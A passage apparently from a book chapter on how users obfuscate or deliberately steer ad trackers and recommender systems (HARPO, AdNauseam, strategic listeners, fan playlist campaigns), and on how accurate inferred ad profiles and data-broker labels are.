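In *HARPO* (2021), Zhang, Psounis and colleagues tried to choose fake visits more effectively (this Zhang is not the one who studied planted Reddit comments). HARPO is a browser extension that makes these visits in a hidden tab while its user browses. It chooses the pages by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards.

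At each fake visit the program chooses one of 193 shopping categories and opens a random product page from it. It bases the choice on the text of the last 20 pages visited and a summary of earlier browsing. The reward is the increase in the tracker's error since the previous fake visit. When the goal is a false profile, one measure of error is

$$L_1=\frac{\text{segments listed only because of the fake visits}}{\text{all segments listed}}.$$

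A segment is an interest category such as "travel-europe". If we take the profile without fake visits as the truth, $L_1$ is one minus the precision. The researchers can also subtract a small penalty each time the program repeats a page, because repetition would make the program easier to detect.

The program needs thousands of attempts to learn, and real trackers respond too slowly for that. The researchers took their segments from Oracle, a data broker that let people look up their own, but a new segment took about two days to appear. So they trained the program on surrogate models instead, as attackers do with fake accounts.

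To build the surrogate models, the researchers created 10,000 test personas, each of which visited 20 pages. They recorded the segments that Oracle assigned and the bids that ten bidders made for ad slots on three websites. They then trained one model per segment to predict whether Oracle would assign it, and one per bidder and slot to predict whether the bid would be unusually high for that bidder. They kept the 20 best segment models and the ten best bid models. The segment models correctly predicted 97 per cent of the cases in which Oracle had assigned the segment, with false alarms in 4 per cent of the others. The bid models were less accurate. They correctly predicted 73 per cent of the unusually high bids, with false alarms in 18 per cent of the other cases, probably because bids also depend on the rest of the auction.

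Finally, the researchers tested HARPO on Oracle and the actual bidders with 100 new personas, each of which visited 100 pages. About a tenth of the visits were fake. The personas' browsing imitated patterns in a 15-year-old set of AOL records. The researchers compared HARPO with versions of AdNauseam and TrackThis, a Mozilla tool that opens a preset list of pages, and with two simpler ways to choose product pages.

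| Source of fake visits | Segments that were false (%) | Segments added or removed | Rise in share of high bids (percentage points) | Average bid compared with no fake visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdNauseam, adapted | 12.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 times |
| TrackThis, adapted | 32.7 | 2.8 | −1.5 | 0.9 times |
| Random product pages | 33.1 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 times |
| Product pages that worked best on average | 31.3 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 2.1 times |
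| HARPO | 43.2 | 5.2 | 43.3 | 6.3 times |

The paper claims that HARPO is up to 16 times better than earlier tools, based on a rise in high bids of 43.3 with HARPO and 2.7 with the adapted AdNauseam. That version opened random advertising pages instead of clicking on the ads a person would have met, so the comparison is not quite with the real tool. HARPO's lead is much smaller for profiles. Opening random product pages made a third of the segments false, and HARPO's learning raised this to 43 per cent. Learning mattered more for bids, where HARPO's average was three times that of the best simpler method.

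HARPO mostly added interests, on average adding 3.89 segments and removing 1.33. These averages imply that the original profile had about six segments, and that about five of them remained in a new profile of about nine. Precision was then about 57 per cent, almost the same as in the invented example, and recall about 79 per cent. Ordinary variation like that in Google's profiles may account for some of the removals and additions. It probably does not explain most of the false segments, because the adapted AdNauseam would have been subject to the same variation and produced only 13 per cent.

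The sixfold rise in bids came from a version of HARPO trained to raise bids. When the researchers trained it to distort profiles instead, bids only about doubled, so a user should not expect one version to achieve both main results. The size of the increase also depends on the starting bid. For personas taken directly from the AOL records, HARPO raised the average bid 19-fold, from $0.09 to $1.71 per thousand ads. In the main test, it raised bids from $0.29 to $1.82, so the final bids were similar.

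Zhang and colleagues treat a higher bid as evidence that the bidder is wrong about the user. This is reasonable here, because nobody had shown an interest in the products. But a higher bid doesn't show what the bidder believes, because HARPO visits product pages and many advertisers will pay more to reach anyone who has looked at a product.

Users can also tell HARPO not to change some segments. When the researchers protected five of 20 segments, the average number of changes to those five fell from 0.71 to 0.12. A person might do this to keep useful ads or to avoid being falsely labeled as having an illness. However, if the tool doesn't add false illness labels, anyone who sees a real one has less reason to doubt it.

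### Can a tracker filter out the noise?

If a company can tell fake activity from real activity, it can delete the fake activity and recover the true profile. Degeling and Herrmann's browser would have been easy to detect, because it spent exactly a minute on every page and never interacted with one. They found no evidence that Google filtered such visits, but Google had little reason to do so while few people used obfuscation.

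Zhang and colleagues tested whether a tracker could detect the fake visits, assuming it saw every page a person visited and had its own copy of each tool. They trained a detector on profiles with and without fake visits, 20,000 visits in all, and held back a fifth of the data for testing. For the same effect on profiles or bids, HARPO was harder to detect than the other tools. The two simpler ways of choosing product pages were nearly as hard to detect, while AdNauseam and TrackThis were much easier. HARPO became easier to detect as the share of fake visits rose, so users have to give up some concealment to get a larger effect.

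The detector judged only the content of the pages. A real tracker could also check whether a page had opened in a background tab, or look for signs of the extension itself. The researchers say that changes to the browser could block both checks, but they did not test HARPO against a detector that used them.

Howe and Nissenbaum reply that filtering can be a success for the user. If an ad network recognises someone as an AdNauseam user and discards all of their clicks, it can no longer profile them by what they click. By default the user also sees ads only on sites that promise not to track visitors, so a filter has no real clicks on other sites to recover. This argument is weaker for TrackMeNot and HARPO, whose users still search and browse normally. A company that can only detect such a user may have to discard the whole profile, but one that can identify each fake query or visit can recover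 the real record. Howe and Nissenbaum accept that a search tool has failed to protect its user if the search engine can pick out the fake queries.

### Who gains and who pays

If HARPO raises the winning bid for a user's attention, the website and the ad exchange earn more, so obfuscation could benefit the companies it is meant to resist. Dishonest website owners could plant insurance pages in visitors' histories to raise bids, and a HARPO user does similar work for them for free. Zhang and colleagues reply that less accurate targeting will make advertisers spend more for each sale and may eventually reduce what websites earn. They argue that this would still cost the industry less than ad blocking, which removes all the revenue. They did not measure any of these effects, which would come after the higher bids.

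The same problem arises with clicks. According to Adland's *AdNauseam* (2016), Zer-Aviv boasted that a few days of browsing could produce hundreds of dollars in fees for the sites a user visits. Advertisers pay those fees, and the ad network takes a share. If the site keeps 68 per cent, as was typical on the exchange Meng and colleagues described in 2014, decoy clicks that earn the site $100 also earn the network about $47. AdNauseam can therefore hurt Google's ad business only by making advertisers trust Google less.

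Some critics call AdNauseam's behaviour click fraud. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that click fraud means clicking for financial gain, that AdNauseam's users gain nothing, and that the software acts on a choice the user is entitled to make. This is a fair reply to the charge of fraud, but an advertiser who may have done nothing wrong still pays for a click from someone who has no interest in the product.

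They also say that their target is tracking, not advertising, and by default AdNauseam ignores ads on sites that promise not to track visitors. But this exception depends on the site, not the advertiser, so a shop that buys a contextual ad, which uses no personal data, still pays for false clicks if the ad appears on a site that hasn't made that promise.

Website owners could also lose ad income because of visitors who use AdNauseam, even if the owners have never heard of it. Google's *Invalid traffic* lists automated clicking tools as a source of invalid traffic and warns that Google may suspend a site's account if it detects too much of this traffic.

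HARPO avoids some of these costs because it does not deliberately click on ads. However, Kim and colleagues found that a single visit to a product page can be enough to trigger re-marketing. If HARPO opens such a page, the shop may pay to show ads to someone who never wanted the product.

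## If a user trains a system on purpose, has it been fooled?

Many people try to influence a recommender in the hope of improving what it shows them, not to hide anything from it. Someone who wants more punk may give a thumbs up to a punk song they dislike, and someone who wants fewer cat videos may scroll past one they would have enjoyed. Like the users of AdNauseam and HARPO, they send signals that do not match what they feel at that moment, but they do it to get better recommendations.

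### A video now or a better feed later

Cen and colleagues express the difference between naive and strategic users as two policies, meaning rules for how to respond to each item. Write $Z_t$ for the item that the system offers at step $t$, $B$ for what the user does with it (watch, skip, like), and $U(Z_t,B)$ for how much the user enjoys that. The naive policy maximises present enjoyment:

$$\pi^{\text{naive}}(Z_t)=\arg\max_B\,U(Z_t,B).$$

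The strategic policy maximises the expected total over all $T$ steps:

$$\pi^{\text{strat}}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\Big].$$

The expected total depends on which items the user thinks the algorithm will offer in response to each action. The model still applies if the user is wrong about this. When $T$ is 1, there is no later item to influence, so the two policies are the same.

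Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who likes cat videos but fears that watching one will bring too many more. In a version with invented numbers, a woman expects to see ten items, and the first is a cat video. Watching it is worth 1 to her now, but she believes the app will then fill her feed with cats, making each of the nine later items worth only 0.3. If she skips it, she gets nothing now but expects a more varied feed worth 0.6 per item.

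$$\text{watch: } 1+9\times 0.3=3.7 \qquad\qquad \text{skip: } 0+9\times 0.6=5.4$$

A strategic user would skip the video that a naive user would watch. Each later item is worth 0.3 more after a skip, so skipping is better only if she expects at least four later items. Her choice also depends on what she thinks the app records. If she believes it counts likes and ignores viewing time, she can watch the video without liking it and expect a total value of $1+9\times 0.6=6.4$.

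The app would be wrong to conclude from the skip that she dislikes cat videos, but right to conclude that she doesn't want a feed full of them. The conclusion about the feed also passes the counterfactual test, because she would have watched the video if she had wanted nothing but cats. Although the skip misleads the app about whether she likes cats, it does not quite fool the app in the sense defined earlier, because she did not skip in order to make any estimate false. She would have had no reason to skip if she had trusted the app not to follow one cat video with nine more.

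### The music player experiment

The two policies lead to different predictions. A naive user's behaviour should not depend on what they believe about the algorithm or on whether more recommendations will follow. Cen and colleagues tested both predictions with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme.

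Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would now pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. They told the rest nothing about how the algorithm learned and asked them to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

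In fact the player chose the songs at random from 196 current hits, whatever the participants did, so only their beliefs differed. On a real service, a person who clicks differently soon hears different songs, so a researcher can't tell whether a later change in behaviour comes from their beliefs or from the songs.

The table shows the average effects on behaviour in the second session. The listening-time figures are approximate conversions from a logarithmic scale.

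| Behaviour | Told that likes count (compared with no description) | Told that listening time counts (compared with no description) | Expecting recommendations (compared with not expecting them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips in a song's first five seconds | No clear difference | No clear difference | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear difference | No clear difference | 6.9 more |
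| Average listening time per song | No clear difference | No clear difference | A fifth shorter |
| Variation in listening time between songs | A fifth smaller, but uncertain | A fifth larger, but uncertain | A quarter smaller |

The clearest contrast is between the two groups who received a one-sentence description of the algorithm. According to the paper's abstract, people who thought that likes counted used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as people who thought that listening time counted. (The averages in the results, 11.7 and 6.4, give a ratio of 1.8.) Changing the description, but not the algorithm, nearly doubled a signal that many recommenders treat as a plain statement of taste.

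The results could reflect experimenter demand, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and then do it. A person who reads that likes matter may click "like" more often just to be helpful. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this explanation. First, each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose, and so could not easily guess that the researchers would compare people who expected recommendations with people who did not. Second, participants also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned to them. For example, those who read about listening time used fewer likes, and those who expected recommendations clicked more on the rest of the player. Third, the effect of expecting recommendations varied with age. It added 5.6 quick skips per session among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, and a wish to please the researchers should not depend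 on age in this way.

The reply about unmentioned behaviour is the most convincing, though the paper overstates one part of it. The paper describes the change in the variation of listening time among people told about likes as significant, but in its own results the change is just short of significance. The argument based on age is weaker, since older and younger people may also differ in how they try to be helpful.

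Cen and colleagues found no sign that the description of the algorithm mattered more to people who expected recommendations. This counts against the simplest strategic account, in which people used more likes to improve their own recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from services like Spotify and assume that likes always matter most. Some participants may also have simply answered in the form the researchers seemed to want. The comparison between people who did and did not expect recommendations is therefore better evidence of planning ahead, especially since the effect on likes was three times as large among people who used music services more than once a week, who presumably care more about good recommendations. Either way, the naive assumption is wrong, because people's clicks depended on what they thought the clicks were for.

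### What people say they do

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47 per cent described clearly strategic behaviour, 28 per cent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. The question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall some. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results evidently varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47 per cent figure.

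*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a similar result from a smaller survey of 100 American TikTok users, nearly 60 per cent of whom said they did something to shape their feeds. Most respondents were aged between 30 and 59, and the sample was older than TikTok's users in general.

One of Cen's participants hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs up to get more punk. Another sometimes doesn't give a thumbs up to a song they like, because they may like only one type of song by that artist and don't want a feed full of similar music. A third leaves playlists of a genre running for a day or two. One person searches Google for a product to see ads for it. A TikTok user told Haupt and colleagues that when their feed gets too dark, they press like on animal videos and comedy, even when they don't enjoy them.

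In the Blink-182 case, the thumbs up gives false information about one song and true information about a genre. Whether the service ends up with a correct estimate depends on how it uses the signal. A service that looks for similar songs will find more punk, as the listener hoped, while one that concentrates on artists will play more Blink-182. The listener has to guess which kind of service it is. (Some of the other answers describe plain obfuscation. One YouTube user gives a thumbs up to things they dislike and a thumbs down to things they like, and even walks out of the room while something plays, in order to be unpredictable.)

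Neither survey shows that this training works, and the music experiment could not, because its songs were random. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a large randomised experiment on a live platform. The platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, and users' behaviour changed during it. The recommender learned from this change and shifted what it showed them. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The users were not trying to retrain the recommender, but the experiment suggests that a short spell of unusual behaviour can have a lasting effect on a feed.

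### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists had studied people who adapt to an algorithm well before they studied strategic users of recommenders. They began with people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan. The standard model, strategic classification, comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues in *Strategic Classification* (2015). It is a game between a Jury, such as a lender, and a Contestant, such as an applicant. The Jury announces a rule $f$, which gives 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. An applicant with features $x$ then presents altered features $x'$, at a cost $c(x,x')$, so as to maximise

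$$f(x')-c(x,x').$$

Approval rather than refusal is worth 2 to the applicant, who will make any change that secures approval and costs less than 2. The Jury wants $f(x')$ to match $h(x)$, the correct decision about the applicant before the change. It can allow for such changes in advance, for instance by requiring a higher score than it would from honest applicants. But Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs, finding a near-optimal rule is computationally intractable, even if the Jury knows the correct decision about everyone. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than all similar rules.

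The correct decision in this model depends only on the original features, so every change counts as cosmetic, and paying off a debt is treated the same as hiding it. Kleinberg and Raghavan corrected this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) describes their model as one in which people choose how to spend effort to raise a score, and a causal graph shows what each kind of effort affects. For example, a student can raise a mark by studying or by copying, but only studying adds to what the student knows. The examiner looks for a marking scheme that makes studying the better use of effort.

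Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the causal distinction explicit. A change is improvement if it alters the quality the decision-maker cares about, and gaming if it alters only the evidence of that quality. They proved that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. For example, a lender who wants to encourage people to become more reliable borrowers must work out which recorded features make them reliable and which are only correlated with reliability.

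The metal fan who plays extra metal so that the service will suggest more of it changes the evidence but not his taste. By the causal definition he is gaming the service, yet its estimate becomes more accurate. This is because he gains nothing from recommendations he will not enjoy, unlike a loan applicant who would default but still wants the loan.

Cen and colleagues describe the model in Levanon and Rosenfeld's *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) as one in which people adapt their behaviour to get the correct decision, whether or not it is favourable. Cen and colleagues' own model adds repetition, since each response to a recommendation is also evidence for the next one. Whether behaviour is deliberate, whether it changes only the evidence, and whether it leads to a false estimate are therefore separate questions. In lending, the answer to all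 three is usually yes, because people have a motive to seem more creditworthy than they are.

A person who doesn't like jazz but plays it every evening to get jazz recommendations may come to like it. The service's estimate that the person likes jazz would then have been false in the first week but true by the tenth, even though the service never corrected it.

### When honesty is costly for minorities

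Strategic behaviour can do harm even when the user and the platform want the same thing. Haupt and colleagues show this with a game in which the platform's only aim is to please its users. New users first watch a random selection of videos. The platform then decides what to recommend to each user based on what they watched, and users know how it decides.

The paper's main example has majority users, minority users and three kinds of video. Both groups like most mainstream videos, and each group also has its own kind, which the other group doesn't like at all. Suppose a minority user enjoys 90 per cent of mainstream videos and 90 per cent of her own group's. The platform recommends her group's videos if she has watched any of them or has watched nothing at all. If she has watched only mainstream videos, it classifies her as a majority user and recommends that group's videos, which she never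 enjoys.

She could watch everything she likes in the first phase, which is worth 0.6 to her on the scale of the example. But the selection is random, and there is a 19 per cent chance that she will watch at least one mainstream video and none of her group's, so that the platform misclassifies her. Good recommendations later are worth 1.8. Watching honestly is therefore worth

$$0.6+0.81\times 1.8\approx 2.05.$$

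If she refuses every mainstream video, she gets only 0.3 from the first phase, but the platform is certain to classify her correctly, so her total is $0.3+1.8=2.10$. She gives up half of her early enjoyment to gain about 2 per cent overall.

The platform then identifies her group correctly but misjudges her taste, because she never watches the mainstream videos she would enjoy. Her behaviour also affects other people. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the members of a group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if they all watched honestly. This is because the platform would then learn a less extreme picture of the group, a change no single member can bring about.

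In the published version of the example, minority users also watch all of their group's videos, including the ones they dislike. This appears to be a mistake, because a user who has refused all mainstream videos is already certain to get the right recommendations. Watching videos she dislikes would reduce her enjoyment and gain her nothing. The wider claim that people exaggerate their group's tastes is still plausible. One TikTok user in the survey takes care to watch videos from the "correct" category to the end, even uninteresting ones. However, nobody has measured how common this is among minorities, or how much they lose by it.

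Their fear may be justified even when nobody behaves strategically. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that collaborative filtering implicitly carries over dislikes as well as likes. If most people who enjoy a popular film dislike the films of some minority culture, a recommender may be unable to recommend both to the same person.

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. The platform could assume that minorities are larger than they appear in its data, though it would then misclassify more of the majority. It could promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos, much like a browser's incognito mode. Minority users could then enjoy those videos freely, but the platform would have less information about users' tastes. Or it could show new users videos that reveal more about their tastes, although the most revealing videos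 may not be the most enjoyable. About 30 per cent of the TikTok users surveyed said they would watch a wider range of videos if the app had a private mode. Some wanted to avoid embarrassment, and others didn't want to clog their feeds.

### Fans who act together

The users described so far were mostly trying to change their own recommendations, but groups of users can also try to change everyone else's. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who want a music service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. The fans agree on the song and on a rule for where to put it. Each fan owns one playlist and adds the song to it once, without reordering the other songs.

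The position matters because the recommender learns which songs tend to follow which. It uses the first few songs of a playlist to suggest the songs most likely to come next, and a song just below the cut-off gets no recommendations. One rule puts the new song directly after the rarest song in the playlist. Few playlists contain that rare song, so a single addition can make the new song one of the most common to follow it. The other rule puts the new song directly before a very popular one, so that many fans promote it in similar contexts. This needs more fans because there is more competition in those contexts.

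The researchers trained a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had released publicly on a million real Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017. They counted how often it recommended the new song for playlists the fans did not control. The percentages below are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Playlists with the song added | Their share of all playlists | Recommended when placed after the rarest song | Recommended when placed at random |
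|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% | 0.46% of playlists | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

With 200 fans, the service recommended the song about 23 times as often as expected from its share of the playlists. Putting it at the same fixed position in every playlist achieved almost nothing. With 20,000 fans, the rule based on popular songs worked better, and the song reached about a fifth of playlists. To find the rarest songs, fans would need to know how popular each song is. Using stream counts collected from Spotify's website in 2024, 10,000 fans could get over 85 per cent of the effect, even though the playlists were at least seven years older.

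The harm to others was small. Even for groups with more than 3 per cent of all playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the new song's recommendations displaced a song that the listener had actually later added. The losses were spread across songs of every level of popularity. But this was a simulation, and nobody heard the recommendations. The simulated fans were also a random sample of playlist owners, while real fans of one artist probably have similar playlists, which could make the effect on listeners outside the group larger or smaller.

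In another kind of campaign, people boost work they would not otherwise choose. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* studies readers who believe an algorithm suppresses marginalised authors and promote their books in response. In the paper's model, the recommender can learn only the strongest patterns in its data, so it learns what the majority likes and recommends popular books to everyone. If enough majority readers also rate a niche book highly, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to learn. If majority readers do this too much, the recommender wrongly treats them as minority readers and their own recommendations get worse.

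The researchers simulated such a campaign with records from Goodreads, a site where readers list their books. They used the records to train a recommender based on a small language model. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign included 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than any real campaign could expect to recruit.

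People in the campaign add books they would not have chosen, so their input misrepresents their own tastes. But it makes the system's estimates about other readers more accurate. The platform may also gain, because its recommendations improve and its users interact with more items. In a survey for the same paper, 32 of 100 people said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people see.

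### Is sincere coordination manipulation?

One argument against calling the music fans manipulators is that they are real people with real playlists, whereas Michael Smith invented listeners with his thousands of accounts. The fans like the song, and adding it to a playlist is an ordinary use of the service. Fans have always recruited other fans, and a radio station that receives 200 requests for a song does not usually think it has been defrauded because the callers know one another. The existing distribution of recommendations is also not a neutral standard. When Baumann and Mendler-Dünner ran the Deezer model without any campaign, 10 per cent of artists received 80 per cent of the recommendations. A new artist can be missing from the recommendations because nobody has heard the song, rather than because people disliked it.

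The argument for calling it manipulation is based on what the recommender learns. The recommender treats each playlist as separate evidence of which songs go well together, so it counts two hundred people following one instruction the same as two hundred who made the same choice independently, even though the first group supplies less evidence. The fans may sincerely like the song, but they put it after the rarest track because the algorithm is easiest to move at that point, not because the song sounds good there. A stranger whose playlist contains the rare track then gets a recommendation that reflects little of her own taste. In the simulation it reflects none of her taste, because the playlists were a random sample, and the recommendation would fail the counterfactual test.

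Each side is right about a different part of what the fans do. If they only agree to play or add a song they like, the service gets accurate information about their taste. The placement rule adds an effect unrelated to anyone's taste, and the table gives some idea of its size. With 2,000 playlists, random placement produced about 40 per cent as many recommendations as the rarest-song rule, and with 200 playlists it produced none. A small group would therefore owe its success almost entirely to the placement, and it is reasonable to call that part manipulation, even if it is mild and in a good cause.

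It also matters whose recommendations change. If the woman who skips a cat video has misjudged the app, she bears the consequences herself and can start watching cats again. Strangers who receive the fans' song never agreed to take part and do not know why they are hearing it. One unwanted song is a small imposition, but the method works equally well for other aims. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists could use it for private gain, and that famous artists could use it to become more famous. A star with millions of fans could organise a far larger group than the newcomer.

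## How accurate are these systems about people?

Most people who use a recommender or see an ad are not trying to influence the system, but companies still draw conclusions about them. A company may label someone a homeowner, a parent or a football fan even if that person never said so. When researchers asked people whether such labels were correct, accuracy ranged from less than half to about 95 per cent, depending on the label and the company.

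### Facts that nobody entered

A system can infer an unstated fact from behaviour that correlates with it. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted the traits of American Facebook users from the pages they had "liked". Fewer than 5 per cent of the users they labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The predictions relied mostly on popular but only moderately informative pages, such as those for Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*.

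Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. In the study, 4.3 per cent of the men were gay, so the odds that a randomly chosen man was gay were about 0.045 to 1. Suppose a page is twice as popular among gay men as among straight men. A like for that page doubles the odds, and five such likes, if they are independent, multiply them by 32:

$$0.045\times 2^5\approx 1.44,\qquad \frac{1.44}{1+1.44}\approx 59\%.$$

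Real likes are not independent, because fans of one singer tend to like similar singers, so the fifth like adds less information than the first. Kosinski and colleagues dealt with this by reducing each user's likes to as few as 30 or 100 broad patterns and learning from the data how much weight to give each one.

The method only works if the company already knows the answer for some people. It can then give a new person the estimate that fits people with similar records, much as collaborative filtering does with films. A person's social links are also evidence, and *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites several studies that inferred sensitive attributes from them. A phone's location at night shows roughly where its owner lives, and the neighbourhood is a clue to income. Companies also link devices that seem to belong to one person or household (Criteo uses email addresses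 to do this), so one family member's browsing can end up in another's profile.

Companies can also buy consumer records from data brokers. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) describes how Oracle's broker, BlueKai, combined web tracking with data from banks, shops' loyalty cards and other brokers. TiVo was one of the ten partners that supplied the most data on the study's participants.

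Bashir and colleagues recruited 220 people in Pakistan and the United States and compared their ad profiles with up to 100 days of their browsing. For the typical participant, browsing could explain at most about 9 per cent of the interests listed by Facebook and the data brokers BlueKai and eXelate. For Google, browsing and searches together could explain 45 per cent. The remaining interests may have come from brokers, from older activity or from participants' phones, since the browsing records covered only a desktop browser.

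### Better than chance, but mostly wrong

A hit rate means little without the base rate, which is the share of people who have the attribute anyway. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people, or 5 per cent, are interested in sailing. A system flags 100 people as interested, including 40 of those 50. Its hit rate is 80 per cent, but 60 of the 100 people it flagged are not interested in sailing.

| | Interested | Not interested | Total |
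|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 100 flags are correct, so precision is 40 per cent and most of the flagged people don't care about sailing. But a random choice of 100 people would include only about five who do. The ratio of the two is called lift:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{base rate}}=\frac{0.40}{0.05}=8.$$

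A company that sells boats would welcome reaching eight times as many enthusiasts with the same number of ads. The 60 people the system wrongly labeled as enthusiasts may not mind, but they probably would if it had wrongly labeled them as ill.

Overall accuracy is a less useful measure. The system is right about 930 of the 1,000 people, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 950.

### What Facebook likes revealed

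Kosinski and colleagues had data from 58,466 volunteers, with an average of 170 Facebook likes each. The volunteers had used a Facebook app that offered psychological tests, and many had also shared their profiles. The researchers took political views, religion and sexual orientation from the profiles, and inferred ethnicity from profile pictures. They trained their model on nine-tenths of the users at a time and tested it on the rest.

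| Distinction | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Man or woman | 93% |
| Gay or straight, men | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight, women | 75% |
| Parents separated or still together when the user was 21 | 60% |

The 88 per cent figure for gay men means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The figure doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the men the model would call gay are gay.

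Outside the study, men are not sorted into such pairs. If the model's scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 80 per cent of gay men would also flag about 21 per cent of straight men. Among 10,000 men with the study's base rate, the model would flag 344 gay men and about 1,970 straight men. Only about 15 per cent of the flags would be correct, though that is still about three and a half times the base rate. A higher threshold would make each flag more reliable but miss more gay men.

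The study also relied on what men had entered in the "Interested in" field of their profiles, so it provides little evidence about men who left the field blank or lied in it, even though these men have the most to lose from a correct guess.

For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation between predicted and measured values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For openness to new experience it was 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's own scores when they took the personality questionnaire twice. These two figures are close partly because the questionnaire was itself an unreliable measure of openness.

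Later work produced similar figures. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between people. Such predictions can help an advertiser choose among millions of users but are a poor basis for judging one of them.

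### Labels for sale

Kosinski and colleagues showed what researchers could infer from good data. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested the labels that brokers were selling to advertisers. In early 2016 they asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ads to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia. Each platform could choose its own data and websites. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, then used its survey panel and Facebook's data to check who had seen the ads.

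On average, 59 per cent of the ads reached men in the right age group, from 40 per cent on the worst platform to 72 per cent on the best. These men made up about 26.5 per cent of internet users, so on average the targeting reached them 2.2 times as often as random selection would have.

Because the platforms had chosen websites as well as people, Neumann and colleagues tested the brokers' data alone by comparing brokers' labels with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. Only 24.4 per cent of the people whom brokers listed as men aged 25 to 54 fitted the description, and the researchers concluded that the brokers had done worse than chance. This conclusion is doubtful, because for most of the combinations of age and gender they could check only men aged 25 to 44. Men of those ages make up about 18 per cent of internet users by the paper's figures, so the brokers did about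 a third better than chance.

For gender alone, an average of 42 per cent of the people whom 14 brokers listed as male were men. For the worst broker, the figure was 26 per cent. If half the panel were men, picking people at random would have been more accurate than using that broker's list. One possible explanation is that the panel contained more women than men, since the 50 per cent benchmark describes the general population. Another is that families share computers. The brokers were right about 51 per cent of the people in households without children and only 37 per cent of those in households with children.

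Brokers seemed to do much better with interests, but these were also more common.

| Broker's label | Correct | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.3 |

A broker's sports label was right almost nine times in ten, but it gave an advertiser less information than the label for ages 35 to 44, which was right only one time in three. The sports label's lift, meaning its accuracy divided by the base rate, was 1.3, and even that may be too high. The researchers counted people as interested in sports if they played, followed or attended any sport, or wanted to read about one, while the base rate came from other published sources that may have used a narrower definition.

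Neumann and colleagues concluded that brokers' data often cost more than they were worth, except for expensive ads. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 15 brokers, found that accuracy depended mainly on who the person was. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate.

### Do people recognise their own profiles?

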